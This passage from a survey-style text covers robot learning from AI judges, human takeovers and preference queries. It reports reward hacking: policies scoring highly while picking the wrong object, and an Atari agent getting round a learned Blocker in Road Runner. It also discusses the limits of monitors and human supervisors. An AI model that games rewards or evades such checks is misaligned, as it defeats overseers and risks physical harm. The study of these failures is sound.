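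A judge that sees images can still miss failures. PLARE's judge receives three images per segment, so it can miss a collision that happens between two of them. Liang and colleagues say that Robometer has no direct access to contact force or grip stability, and may miss a failure until it becomes visible. For example, a loose grip on a mug may look good until the mug falls and the score drops.

Timing is easier to recover, because a robot records its own movements as numbers. In *PRIMT*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave these records to a language model and selected images to a vision-language model. They argue that the language model follows the order and speed of events better but can report contacts between objects that never happened. They found the vision-language model better at telling where things are, but say it misses subtle changes over time.

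PRIMT asks each judge the same question several times, with the two runs in varying order, and takes the majority answer. It then calculates a confidence from the judge's own stated confidence and the share of answers that agree:

confidence = ½ · average stated confidence + ½ · share of answers that agree

If four answers out of five agree, with an average stated confidence of 0.9, the result is 0.85. When the two judges disagree, PRIMT gives more weight to the vision-language model if the runs look very different, and to the language model if one motion is much more abrupt than the other. If neither judge is confident, PRIMT assigns the pair no preference.

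PRIMT also tries to identify the moment that made a run better. A language model worsens the preferred run with a small edit, such as closing the gripper slightly late. The reward model then learns to score the original higher than the edited version at the edited step and almost the same everywhere else. This could help with the mug that falls several seconds after a loose grip. But the edit leaves most of the later recording unchanged, and a real gripper that closed too late might miss the mug.

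On eight simulated tasks, policies that learned from PRIMT's labels did better than those that learned from a single kind of judge. They nearly matched policies trained on labels from expert-written rewards, and beat them on two tasks. Giving one model all the text and images together worked poorly, so the way of combining the two judgements mattered. The team also had a physical arm lift and stack blocks.

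PRIMT's records could in principle include readings from a force sensor. But an ordinary program can compare those readings with a limit more reliably than a language model can, and a safety filter can do so before the robot's next action. A language model would be more useful for choosing the limit, since an egg needs a gentler grip than a pan, but none of these experiments tested whether models choose such limits well.

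### Training against the judge

A pretrained judge can fail in the same way as Tien and colleagues' reward models, which were accurate on recordings but misled the policies trained with those models. In the real-arm experiment, RoboReward often gave its highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object. The high score ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake, a clear case of reward hacking.

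Reinforcement learning can amplify a judge's small errors. If the mug robot initially picks up the right mug in 20% of attempts and the wrong one in 10%, and the judge gives full marks for both, only 10% of the scores are wrong. But both mugs earn the same reward, so if the wrong one is easier to reach, the policy may come to pick it up nearly every time. The average score would then approach its maximum while the robot almost always failed.

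Robometer made this mistake less often, probably because its training data included runs of the wrong task. Liang and colleagues warn that it may still not recognise rare or unusual failures, and say they didn't train it to predict safety-critical states. A policy could therefore learn a fast, dangerous motion that completes the task and scores well. Forty-five minutes of practice on two tasks is too little to show what a policy would learn with more.

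PLARE is less exposed to this problem because its policy learns from fixed recordings, so it can't try new motions and find ones that Gemini wrongly favours. The same applies when a language model helps to rank recorded runs, as in GRAPE. A policy can still learn bad behaviour from wrong labels, but people can inspect the recordings and labels before training begins.

Using a model to detect failures is also safer than training a policy on its scores. Liang and colleagues tested failure detection on 100 recordings from a real arm, 70 of them failures. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses failures or raises false alarms. Robometer averaged 0.81 and GPT-5 mini 0.33. Robometer scored only 0.58 on folding a towel, so it is not accurate enough to be the only safeguard. A developer who wants an independent check should also use different models for training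 and monitoring, because the policy may already have learned to satisfy the model used in training.

Even without reward hacking, a model's labels may add little. In *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment*, Wulff, Tavella and colleagues (2026) used a learned score to build preference pairs for a robot that pushes blocks around a table. Training on these pairs only matched ordinary supervised fine-tuning, although it reduced the need for human annotation.

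### What people still have to judge

On this evidence, developers can use a model to sort recordings by visible success, detect when a robot has stalled or dropped something, and check plans for obvious hazards. An occasional mistake in these tasks does limited damage as long as there is another safeguard between the model's judgement and the robot's actions. A person should still check a sample of the labels. Checking 200 labels at seven seconds each would take about 23 minutes and would be enough to measure an accuracy near 70% to within about 6 percentage points. It could also reveal whether the mistakes have something in common.

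People still need to decide how much risk is acceptable, set the limits on force, and watch what a policy does after training on a model's scores. A high score from any model is not enough evidence to let a robot practise near a child. VLP's 97.4% agreement still leaves about one wrong label in 38, and that figure comes from simulated tasks with buttons, doors, drawers, taps and windows.

Judgments about a user's taste are even harder to delegate to a model. In these experiments, the correct answers came from simulator rewards, task success or a benchmark's answer key, never from a particular user's choices. For example, Gemini's instruction for the safe was to open the door as wide as possible, which doesn't account for an owner who wants it opened gently. The results therefore show only that model labels often match a fixed definition of the task, not that they match even the average person's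 taste.

A judge that predicted the average preference perfectly would still fail many users. If 70% of owners want their mugs carried slowly and 30% want them carried quickly, a judge that always chooses the slower run is wrong for the 30% every time. More labels from the same judge would only reinforce the majority's choice in the policy. Owners can add a wish to the instruction, but many people don't know what they like until they see it. Text from the web also can't show which of the three ways of folding trousers in Moletta and colleagues' experiment a particular household uses.

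## Real trials under human supervision

Many robotics teams accept real trials and have a person watch them, because someone standing beside a robot can stop it when it is about to drop a mug, which a model that scores recordings can't do. The teams then train the policy on what that person does.

A person intervenes during a rollout by stopping the robot or taking over its controls. The intervention can prevent an accident, and it also provides training data by marking a point where the person wanted something different. In FlowPRO, operators rewound the scene before correcting the robot, while most other methods let the person continue from wherever the robot went wrong.

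### What a takeover reveals

Suppose the mug robot drifts to the left of the shelf and its owner grabs the controls. This doesn't necessarily mean that the owner's next movement was better than the robot's would have been. Nobody sees what the robot would have done without the intervention. It may have been about to correct itself, and the owner may only have been worried.

Simulation can give a rough estimate of how often human corrections help. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight people supervise simulated robot arms learning three tasks. The team also trained a separate policy to master each task and used its value estimates to judge every action. The human's action was better than the robot's in only 52–70% of corrections, and 30% of takeovers left the arm further from finishing. This may be partly because people preferred a different solution, such as gripping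 an object from the left when the robot was learning to grip it from the right.

People also reacted to stalled progress rather than to single bad actions. The robot's individual actions at the moment of takeover were about as good as its others. The instructions may partly explain this, since the team had asked participants to step in when the robot was failing or making too little progress. Participants also had no real accident to fear, so the study provides little evidence about takeovers prompted by danger. Even a model based on stalled progress predicted takeovers poorly. It flagged 61% of the moments when people intervened, but people intervened at only 18% of the moments it flagged.

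Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, give a formula for the decision to intervene:

P(intervene) = Φ(value of own action − expected value of robot's action − c)

Φ, like σ, turns any number into a probability, and c is the effort of taking over. The person has to decide whether to intervene before seeing what the robot does, so the formula uses what they expect it to do. Suppose the robot's hand is moving quickly towards a jar on the edge of the counter, and c is 2. If the jar is plastic and the person's own action would be better by 1, they intervene 16% of the time. If the jar is glass and their action would be better by 3, they intervene 84% of the time.

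By the same formula, the person in the plastic example leaves the robot alone 84% of the time, even though they expect it to do something worse than they would, so silence can be weak evidence of approval. A person may stay silent because the expected mistake isn't worth the effort of preventing, because they trust the robot too much, or because they are looking elsewhere. If a stop button within easy reach cuts c to 0, the same person intervenes 84% of the time for the plastic jar too.

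Korkmaz and Bıyık train a policy to account for both when the supervisor takes over and when the supervisor doesn't. After 15 supervised runs per task, their method did best or tied for best on four simulated tasks. But the simulated supervisors in those tests followed the formula that the method assumes, which has no term for a supervisor who isn't paying attention.

### Taking over and blocking

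In the original version of DAgger, the imitation method that FlowPRO's team used for comparison, a weighted coin toss at every step decides whether the expert or the learner controls the machine. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argued that this is dangerous in a car and makes the expert steer worse, because the car often doesn't respond to the expert's steering. In their version, the human decides when to take over and keeps control until the car is safe again. The method then adds only the human's recovery actions to the training demonstrations.

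Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars, with a safety driver on board. Over roughly equal amounts of driving, the policy trained by plain imitation had one collision and left the road six times. DAgger's policy had one collision and left the road once, and HG-DAgger's did neither. Kelly and colleagues caution that this was too little driving to prove much. They also say their method is unsuitable wherever the expert can't recognise and react to danger quickly.

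In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person blocked a learning agent's actions rather than demonstrating what to do. The person watched the agent play three Atari video games and replaced any action that would cause a "catastrophe", such as losing a life. The agent also received a penalty for each blocked attempt. After about four and a half hours, a neural network called the Blocker, trained to imitate the person's decisions, took over the blocking for the rest of training.

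The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in two games where the rule was simple, but it failed in *Road Runner*, where a bird flees from a coyote. The agent could earn more points by dying at the right moment and replaying the first level. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames, long after the human had left, the agent got around it with a new form of reward hacking. It ran to the top right corner of the screen and waited for the coyote. The Blocker didn't stop it, presumably because it had learned from too few similar examples.

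Some of the human's labels were also wrong, even though the researchers had made them themselves while watching the game in slow motion. They spent 20 minutes correcting the labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut deaths from one in 500 frames to one in 10,000.

Their estimate of the human time required is:

time = seconds per judgement × frames per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In the game Pong, collecting 120 examples of attempted catastrophes took about four hours, at 0.8 seconds per frame and 166 frames per attempt. The agent attempted catastrophes often because it was a beginner. If it had already been careful and attempted one only every 100,000 frames, collecting the same number of examples would have taken 110 days. Training an automatic replacement for the human supervisor therefore takes longer when the robot is safer.

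### Labels from interventions

Action Preference Optimization, which Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, applies preference training to vision-language-action models without needing matched pairs. It works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model on demonstrations and run it with a person watching.
2. When the person takes over, label the robot's previous ten actions as undesirable.
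3. Label the person's corrections as desirable, along with the demonstrations and the robot's remaining actions.
4. Train on the labels, then run the improved policy and repeat.

The score of an action is r = log(π/π_ref), as in DPO with β at 1. Training maximises:

λ_D · σ(r − z) for a desirable action, and λ_U · σ(z − r) for an undesirable one

Here z is the KL divergence from the reference policy, and the two λs are weights. If z is 0 and both weights are 1, doubling the probability of a correction raises its term from 0.50 to 0.67, and halving the probability of a mistake raises the mistake's term by the same amount.

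The weights address a problem with action tokens. If the correct movement is 4 millimetres, a token for 5 and a token for 50 are both simply wrong, although the second is a much bigger error. Xia and colleagues therefore measure the distance between each recorded action and the one the policy would now take. They divide it by the total for the training batch to get a share w, and set:

λ_D = 1 − e^(−β_D · w), and λ_U = e^(−β_U · w)

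With both βs at 5, a correction with a share of 0.4 has a weight of 0.86, and one with a share of 0.1 has a weight of 0.39. Mistakes with the same shares have weights of 0.14 and 0.61. Training therefore concentrates on corrections the policy is far from making and mistakes it is still close to making.

The team collected 20 supervised runs on a real arm that had to fit a square piece onto a stick. Each table cell gives the success rate over 20 attempts. The last three columns show the results when the researchers moved the stick, changed the tablecloth or changed the stick's colour.

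| Training | Usual set-up | Stick moved | New tablecloth | New colour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstrations only | 65% | 25% | 10% | 25% |
| DAgger | 65% | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| Trajectory-wise preferences | 75% | 40% | 20% | 45% |
| Action Preference Optimization | 85% | 55% | 30% | 55% |

Across all four conditions, the method succeeded in 45 of 80 attempts, compared with 25 for the starting policy and 36 for the trajectory-wise method. The improvement over the starting policy is almost certainly real, but the lead over the trajectory-wise method could be due to chance. In simulation, the average success rate over four tasks rose from 40.5% to 48%. DAgger brought no improvement in either test, so learning from the robot's failures seems to have helped.

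The labels are crude. If the arm acts 20 times a second, the rate at which the team recorded its demonstrations, ten actions cover half a second. A loose grip that began three seconds before the takeover would then count as desirable. The method also treats the absence of a takeover as approval, which can be wrong, as the jar example shows.

### RECAP and π*0.6

The robotics company Physical Intelligence judges every stretch of a run, including those in which nobody stepped in. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026), in *π*0.6*, call the method RECAP and the resulting model π*0.6. (FlowPRO's comparison with "PI0.6*" used a simplified version.)

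A person first marks each run as a success or a failure. Each step adds a penalty of 1, and a failed run ends with a large extra penalty. A value network then learns to predict the remaining penalty from the camera images and the instruction. In a run that will succeed, the remaining penalty equals the number of steps left.

The advantage of a stretch of actions is the change in this prediction, minus the number of steps used. If the mug robot's value is −100, it is predicted to need 100 more steps. If the value is −85 ten steps later, the advantage is −10 − 85 + 100 = 5, because the robot has saved five steps. If the robot has instead fumbled the mug and the value is −130, the advantage is −40. In one failed run on a real robot, the value fell when the arm tipped over a water filter.

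RECAP turns each advantage into a label by comparing it with a threshold for the task. During training, the policy receives the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" as an extra input and learns to imitate the actions that go with each. When the robot is put to work, the input is always "positive". If the robot gripped the mug by its handle in 20% of all recorded attempts but in 40% of the positive ones, asking for a positive action would double how often it uses the handle. The policy can therefore learn from poor runs without copying them. The method also suits flow matching because it needs no action probabilities.

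Amin and colleagues make an exception for human corrections, labelling them all as positive whatever the value network predicts. They acknowledge that operators don't always act well and that taking over can disrupt the robot. The Q-OIL results suggest this matters, although the participants used simple controls in a simulator.

The training data combine demonstrations, autonomous runs and supervised runs. For box assembly, each of two rounds added 600 autonomous runs and 360 in which an operator could step in. For folding T-shirts, each round added 300 autonomous runs and no corrections. Results on laundry folding were worse without the autonomous runs.

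Compared with the same model fine-tuned on demonstrations, RECAP more than doubled successes per hour on two of the hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved their failure rates. Success rates passed 90% on every task except varied laundry. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. The company ran these tests itself, in the settings where it had collected the training data.

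Halving the failure rate also doesn't mean that the accident rate halved. In box assembly, most failures came from running out of time. The robot gets the same penalty for running out of time as for spilling boiling coffee if both end in failure, and a penalty for each step favours speed. A robot that saves a second by slamming a mug onto the shelf therefore scores better, unless someone marks the run as a failure.

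Teegavarapu and colleagues treat corrections more cautiously. Their method, Q-OIL, adds a small bonus to the reward for corrected actions, which encourages the robot to try similar ones. Reinforcement learning passes value back from each action to the one before it, so a simple bonus would also raise the value of the mistake that prompted the correction, and the robot could learn to get into trouble. Q-OIL prevents this by estimating all future rewards with a second value network trained without the bonus.

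The team used it to correct a pretrained model on two tasks with a two-armed robot. The robot put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 attempts, compared with none for a method that imitated the corrections alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. Training took 17 human takeovers instead of 36. On a pouring task, the robot succeeded in seven of ten attempts instead of three, a difference that could be due to chance.

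### Can a supervisor prevent the harm?

All of these methods improve the policy, but whether they are safe to run near people depends on the supervisor acting in time. Suppose the supervisor takes 0.7 seconds to act, slightly less than the 0.8 seconds per judgement in the Pong experiment. A robot hand moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 35 centimetres before the stop command arrives, far enough to hit a child 30 centimetres away. At 0.1 metres per second, it travels 7 centimetres, so slow trials are much safer, though they take longer and RECAP's reward favours speed.

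Slowing the arm doesn't slow a falling object. A mug that slips off a 90-centimetre counter reaches the floor in 0.43 seconds, so the supervisor has to notice the loose grip before the mug falls. Saunders and colleagues tested human blocking only on catastrophes that a player could avoid at the last moment, and they expect it to be less useful for catastrophes that can't be avoided that late.

Supervisors also have lapses of attention. One who stops the robot in 95% of dangerous moments still misses one in 20 on average. As the robot improves, trouble becomes rarer and the supervisor has less to do, which makes it harder to stay alert.

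The obvious way to cut costs is to have each person supervise several robots. In Q-OIL's pouring task, a human was in control for 10.7% of the training steps. If five such robots needed help independently, two or more would need it at once about 9% of the time. That is tolerable if one of them has only stalled and can wait, but not if both are about to spill something. This arrangement also requires someone to notice when each robot needs help.

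*UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a program that decides when to intervene, chooses the correction and hands control back. A human can take over if needed. The program learns alongside the policy, so its early judgements may be poor. *Road Runner* also shows that a policy can find cases that a learned supervisor misses.

Even an alert supervisor misses some harms. Excessive force is hard to see, and a mug left too close to the edge of a table may fall after everyone has gone. Automatic safety filters can react faster than a person, but only to hazards that somebody has specified.

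An accident-free record under supervision also describes the robot and its supervisor together. If 1,500 supervised trials pass without an accident, the 3/n rule puts their combined accident rate below one in 500, but it gives no such limit for the robot alone. Developers also need to count the supervisor's interventions and judge, perhaps with a simulator, how many prevented harm.

### Remote operators and trials in homes

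Home-robot makers already use remote operators. When 1X began taking orders for its NEO robot in October 2025, it said owners could schedule one of its staff to guide the robot through chores it hadn't been trained to do. This completes the chore and provides new training data. But an operator who connects for one chore can't stop the robot during the others, and any delay in the connection adds to the operator's reaction time. With an extra 0.2 seconds, the hand in the earlier example travels 45 centimetres instead of 35.

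In September 2026, Figure, another maker of humanoid robots, reported that its robot completed 56% of tasks in trials in 30 unfamiliar homes. At that rate, if a household gave the robot 20 chores a day, a person would have to finish about nine of them. Like RECAP's failure rate, the completion rate doesn't measure safety.

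## Learning a user's preference from few questions

A household robot may put every mug on the shelf but do it in a way its owner dislikes. It can show the owner pairs of clips and ask which is better, but the owner's patience is limited. DROPJ's user answered 500 questions in about an hour as part of an experiment, whereas someone who has just come home from work might answer ten.

### What ten answers can tell

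A choice between two clips gives the robot at most one bit, enough to halve the number of possibilities, so ten answers can distinguish at most 2^10, or 1,024, different preferences. Suppose a user's preference for how the robot handles a mug has five aspects (speed, height, grip, noise and distance from the kettle), each with four levels. That makes 4^5 = 1,024 combinations, so the robot would need ten perfectly chosen questions and ten correct answers to identify the right one.

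People sometimes pick the clip that fits their taste less well, which reduces how much a robot can learn from each answer. If the owner picks the better-fitting clip 90% of the time, each answer carries at most 0.53 bits, and ten answers can distinguish about 40 possibilities. At 73%, the rate the Bradley–Terry formula gives when the clips' scores differ by one point, each answer carries at most 0.16 bits, and ten answers can distinguish only about three.

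Reinforcement learning from comparisons has often needed thousands of answers. PEBBLE (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) chooses questions on which several copies of its reward model disagree, much as Christiano and colleagues did. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) reports that PEBBLE needed 25,000 comparisons to learn to open a drawer. A program supplied the answers, but a person taking seven seconds for each would have needed about 49 hours. The robot presumably used most of those comparisons to learn what opening a drawer is, rather than how anyone likes it done.

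### Choosing the question

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, had the robot work out which comparison to show next. They described a trajectory by a few features, such as speed and distance to other cars, and a person's taste by a list of weights ω, one for each feature. The reward is the sum of each feature times its weight. After each answer, the robot updates its belief about the weights:

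P(ω | answer) ∝ P(answer | ω) · P(ω)

Weights that predicted the answer become more probable, and the others become less probable. The team's rule, called volume removal, picks the question whose answer should remove the most probability from the current set of weights:

maximise E[1 − P(answer | ω)]

If the robot expects the owner to choose the first clip with probability p, this score equals 1 − p² − (1 − p)². It is highest, at 0.5, when p is one half, so the rule favors questions whose answers the robot can't predict. In simulated driving, the method learned faster than one that didn't choose its questions.

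*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) identified a flaw in the volume removal rule. A robot may be unable to predict an answer because people's tastes differ, or because the two clips look the same. Volume removal gives both kinds of question the same score, and two identical clips get the highest score possible. The rule works in practice only because the search for the best question usually settles on a different question.

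Their alternative is to maximise information gain:

information = H(answer) − E[H(answer | ω)], where H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H measures, in bits, the uncertainty about an answer. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the owner will say. The second is how unsure an owner with given tastes would be of the answer, averaged over the possible tastes.

Suppose the owner's favourite carrying speed is 10, 20, 30 or 40 centimetres per second, and the robot thinks all four are equally likely. It could ask any of these questions:

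| Speeds shown (cm/s) | Owners who like 10 or 20 pick the first | Owners who like 30 or 40 pick the first | Volume removal score | Information gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 and 35 | 100% | 0% | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| 24 and 26 | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| 15 and 100 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 bits |

Asking an owner to compare 15 and 35 rules out two of the four speeds. Comparing 24 and 26 rules out none, because nobody can see the difference. If owners answered the 15-and-35 question correctly only 90% of the time, its information gain would fall to 0.53 bits, but its volume removal score would stay at 0.5.

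Bıyık and colleagues also worked out when the robot should stop asking questions. They score each question by its information gain minus a penalty, such as one for the owner's time. The robot stops when even the best question scores below zero.

Bıyık and colleagues tested 100 simulated users on each of four tasks, including driving and reaching around obstacles, and found that choosing questions by information gain recovered the weights faster than choosing them by volume removal. They then asked 15 people about simulated driving and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 people about a physical Fetch robot. Each person answered 30 questions per task, half chosen by each rule. People found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks. On the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour learned from those questions. The team didn't compare learned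 behaviours on the physical robot because computing the best motions for it would have taken too long.

Participants had ranked the features by importance before they started, which probably made them more consistent than an ordinary owner would be. Bıyık later estimated a tenfold improvement over earlier methods such as volume removal, though he was assessing his own group's method.

A demonstration can narrow down what the user might want before the robot asks its first question. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) used demonstrations to estimate the reward roughly and comparisons to refine it. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) combined this approach with using information gain to choose questions and a rule for when to stop asking. An owner who can guide the arm once,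 even clumsily, may have several fewer questions to answer.

### Reusing earlier learning

A robot that has already learned to open windows and drawers shouldn't need to start from nothing with a door. Hejna and Sadigh trained a reward model on ten earlier tasks so that it would adapt quickly to a new one. If ψ stands for the model's parameters and L_i for its comparison loss on earlier task i, the training minimises:

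Σ L_i(ψ − α∇L_i(ψ))

The expression in brackets is the model after one small training step on task i. This method, a form of meta-learning, optimizes for parameters that fit each task well after a small adjustment, whereas ordinary pretraining would optimize for parameters that already fit the earlier tasks. When new answers arrive, the model returns to its pretrained parameters and adapts again to all the answers so far.

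On six new simulated tasks from Meta-World, the method reached almost 100% success on nearly all of them with 1,250 comparisons, a twentieth of PEBBLE's largest budget of 25,000. Programs again supplied the answers. A person would need almost two and a half hours to answer that many, which is still too long for a single chore.

Hejna and Sadigh also tested real users on four simulated tasks, with far fewer questions. They consider about a hundred answers a reasonable number to request from a person. With human answers, their method learned to close a window, but PEBBLE didn't. When the reward models disagreed most about a pair, the two options often looked identical to people, much as with volume removal. The team added a skip button and a larger number of randomly chosen questions.

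Pretraining can also bias how a robot does a new task. The pretrained model biased the robot toward grasping the door's handle before closing it, although slamming the arm into the door also worked. An owner would probably like that bias, but might dislike another one from earlier tasks and have to use some answers to correct it. The team also moved policies from simulation to a physical arm, which stopped about 6 centimetres from its target position on average, compared with 10 to 13 for PEBBLE. An error of 6 centimetres could still cause a robot to miss the shelf when putting away a mug.

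Another approach is to train one policy with adjustable objectives. *MO-VLA* (Yang, Wu and Jing, 2026) starts with a vision-language-action model trained by imitation, then fine-tunes it by reinforcement learning on several objectives at once. It also feeds a preference signal into the part of the network that produces actions. Yang, Wu and Jing report that this balanced the objectives better while keeping a high success rate in Meta-World simulations.

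With such a policy, the robot only has to find the right settings for its owner. Three settings with five levels each make 125 combinations, which seven either-or questions could tell apart if the owner answered them perfectly. In principle, all the risky practice would happen before the robot reached the home. But Yang and colleagues list safety, along with speed and smoothness, as a quality users care about, and a developer shouldn't let an owner give up the force limit to get a faster robot.

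### Finding the features that matter

All of these reductions in the number of questions depend on describing behaviour by the right features. If an owner cares about noise but the robot's features cover only speed and height, the robot can't learn to be quiet, however many questions it asks.

*Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić, 2025) introduces CLEA, a method that learns features from what people do while customising a robot. In the first study, 25 people designed signals for Kuri, a small wheeled robot that helps to find lost items. They chose sounds, head movements and videos for its screen to show, for example, that it was searching. They could scroll through up to 100 options at a time and try any that interested them on the robot.

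Each person tried about 73 options on average and answered about 15 direct questions, each a choice of one favourite from three. Trying an option took 9 seconds and answering a question took 27. CLEA treats the options that someone tried as similar to one another and different from the ones they ignored. For two behaviours A and P from the same group and one behaviour N from the other, the loss is:

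loss = max(d(A, P) − d(A, N) + α, 0)

Here d is the squared distance between two behaviours' features, and α is a margin. If α is 1, d(A, P) is 0.5, and d(A, N) is 1, the loss is 0.5. Training pulls A and P together and pushes N away from A until the loss reaches zero.

In the second study, 42 other people each ranked five behaviours ten times, giving 100 pairwise comparisons per person. Dennler and colleagues measured how closely the learned weights matched each person's favourite, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. Features that used CLEA did best in 13 of 15 tests. The highest average over the 100 comparisons was only 0.44, and the best version of CLEA differed between videos, sounds and movements. The results suggest that one group's browsing can reduce the number of questions another group needs to answer, but the study concerned a robot's signals, where a bad choice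 is only annoying.

Like ReCouPLe, some other methods use the reasons behind people's choices. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) added questions about features to comparisons of driving styles, which made learning faster in simulation than using comparisons alone. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024), Peng, Sun and colleagues also drew conclusions from what people leave out.

Suppose two clips of the mug robot differ in speed, height, noise and route, and the owner prefers the first "because it's slower". The method assumes the other three features didn't matter, so it swaps their values between the clips in every combination and keeps the owner's choice as the label. Three features give 2³ = 8 combinations, including the original, so one answer becomes eight labelled pairs. People also say which value they prefer for individual features, and training adds the loss on those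 answers to the usual comparison loss.

Peng and colleagues tested this on a mushroom-choosing task rather than a robot. With simulated answers, the method needed fewer examples than plain comparisons, especially when only one of the six features mattered. They then recruited 36 people online, 12 for each of three types of question, and asked each person 30 questions. The full method again learned more accurate rewards, and the team found no significant increase in effort over plain comparisons, though with only 12 people per group they could easily have missed one. Participants followed reward functions the researchers gave them, so the study doesn't show how well people can explain their own tastes.

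As with ReCouPLe, training may teach the robot to ignore something the owner cares about but didn't mention, such as distance from the kettle. Peng and colleagues reduce this risk by swapping only values that appeared in the two clips, so the method wouldn't generate a clip in which the robot brushes past the kettle.

### Acting on a known preference

A robot may know exactly what its owner wants and still be unable to do it. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 37 preferences on simulated household tasks. Some preferences concern motion, such as avoiding part of the table, and others concern skill, such as leaving a mug's handle facing outwards. Others concern a user profile. For example, a user who likes to protect the table would want a coaster.

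The benchmark gives the robot each preference in words, so the robot doesn't have to infer it. Each run scores 0, ¼, ¾ or 1 for how well it satisfies the preference, and scores 0 if the task fails. The table shows results for π0.5, the best of six current policies without preference training. The last two columns give average satisfaction after fine-tuning on demonstrations of the preferences.

| Preference | Task success before | Satisfaction before | Satisfaction after | Satisfaction after, new layout |
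| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motion | 98% | 24% | 85% | 43% |
| Skill | 100% | 25% | 77% | 27% |
| User profile | 19% | 19% | 85% | 21% |

Before fine-tuning, the policy completed every skill task, but its score was no better than if every run had received the lowest mark above zero. Fine-tuning helped a lot in familiar scenes, but much of the benefit disappeared when the objects were arranged differently, so an owner who rearranges the kitchen might have to teach the robot again.

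A program generated the demonstrations, averaging more than 100 trajectories per task, which is more than any household could supply. The order of training also mattered. When Li and colleagues taught ordinary tasks first and preferences afterwards, success on the ordinary tasks was only 52%, compared with 91% when they mixed the two kinds of data. Developers who let a robot learn from its owner after delivery may therefore need to keep retraining it on its original data as well.

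The benchmark measures how well policies follow preferences, but not how many questions they need. It also uses no physical robots and excludes preferences that people can't easily put into words.

### Changing tastes and contexts

The belief update assumes that the owner's taste stays the same. Suppose each answer is 90% reliable and the robot is deciding between "likes slow" and "likes fast". Each answer for slow multiplies the odds by nine, so after ten such answers the robot is almost certain. If the owner then changes their mind, it takes ten answers for fast just to bring the odds back to even.

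A robot could gradually forget old answers. If it asks ten questions a month and halves the weight of every answer each month, its evidence never amounts to more than 20 fresh answers. It would adapt faster, but it could never learn a complicated taste very precisely, and the owner would have to keep answering questions for as long as they had the robot.

Some preferences change depending on what has just happened. In *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries*, Basu, Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a driver who lets one car merge, becomes frustrated and refuses to let in the next. A method that learns a single reward treats the second choice as noise. Their method uses linked questions, in which the user sees an opening scene, compares clips, then makes another comparison that continues from the chosen clip. From the answers, it learns two sets of weights and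 a rule for switching between them.

In simulation, the method learned both sets of weights, but the tests used hundreds of questions. The team then collected answers to 50 linked questions to build a common starting point, and tested the method on ten real people. The two sets of weights it learned for each person were nearly the same. Basu and colleagues suggest that legal driving leaves little room for variation and that their simulator may not have been realistic enough to frustrate anyone.

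The robot also needs more answers when tastes depend on context. If an owner wants full and empty mugs handled differently, the 1,024 possible tastes become 1,024², or about a million, and identifying the right pair takes 20 perfect answers instead of ten. The robot can ask fewer questions by assuming that the two tastes are mostly the same, but if it has asked only about empty mugs, it may carry a full one too fast.

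### Two people in one household

Suppose Ana always prefers the slower clip, Ben always prefers the faster one, and the robot doesn't know who is answering. If they answer equally often, their choices look like those of one person who doesn't care about speed. Basu and colleagues cite a proof that pairwise comparisons can identify only a single reward, not a mixture of several.

Rankings of three clips can distinguish two people with opposite preferences from one person with no preference. Ana ranks the clips slow, medium, fast, and Ben ranks them fast, medium, slow, so the medium clip never comes first. Someone with no preference would put it first a third of the time. Bıyık describes a method that learns several people's rewards from such rankings. At home, it would be simpler for the robot to ask who is answering and keep a separate record for each person, though each would then have to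 answer a full set of questions.

A robot that knows two people's preferences must still decide what to do when they conflict. If Ana likes a speed of 10 centimetres per second and Ben likes 40, the average of 25 may please neither. In *LIBERO-PeRM*, giving a policy two conflicting preferences at once reduced average preference satisfaction from 63% to 48%, even though the benchmark counted only whichever preference the robot satisfied better. When two preferences were compatible, a policy that had learned them separately satisfied both at once in only 25% of tests. The benchmark doesn't test whether a robot notices a conflict or asks the people to resolve it.

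### Questions that are too dangerous to show

The most informative question may require a dangerous demonstration. To learn how close it may pass to a child, a robot could ask someone to compare clips of it passing at 60 centimetres and at 10. Information gain doesn't measure the danger, but Bıyık and colleagues' cost term could account for it. Comparing two clips gives at most one bit of information, so any cost above one bit would rule the question out. However, somebody has to recognise the danger and set the cost beforehand.

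It is safer to choose questions only from behaviour that has already passed fixed safety checks. Dennler and colleagues similarly assume that every behaviour in their library completes the task without errors. This restriction often rules out few useful questions. If the robot must always stay at least 50 centimetres from a child, it doesn't need to ask whether the owner would accept 20. It must also keep to that limit when its learned weights give a closer pass a higher score.

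Some preferences concern dangerous moments. An owner may prefer that the robot grab at a slipping plate, or that it move back and let the plate fall, and the robot could not learn which by asking only about safe clips. If its world model is accurate enough, it could ask about an imagined clip, as ReQueST does.

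## Learning from what users say

Suppose the mug robot carries a mug past a wine glass and its owner says "slower near the glass". The owner has said what to change, in which direction and where. To express the same wish by comparison, the owner would have to watch two clips and choose one, and the choice wouldn't show whether speed, height or route had decided it.

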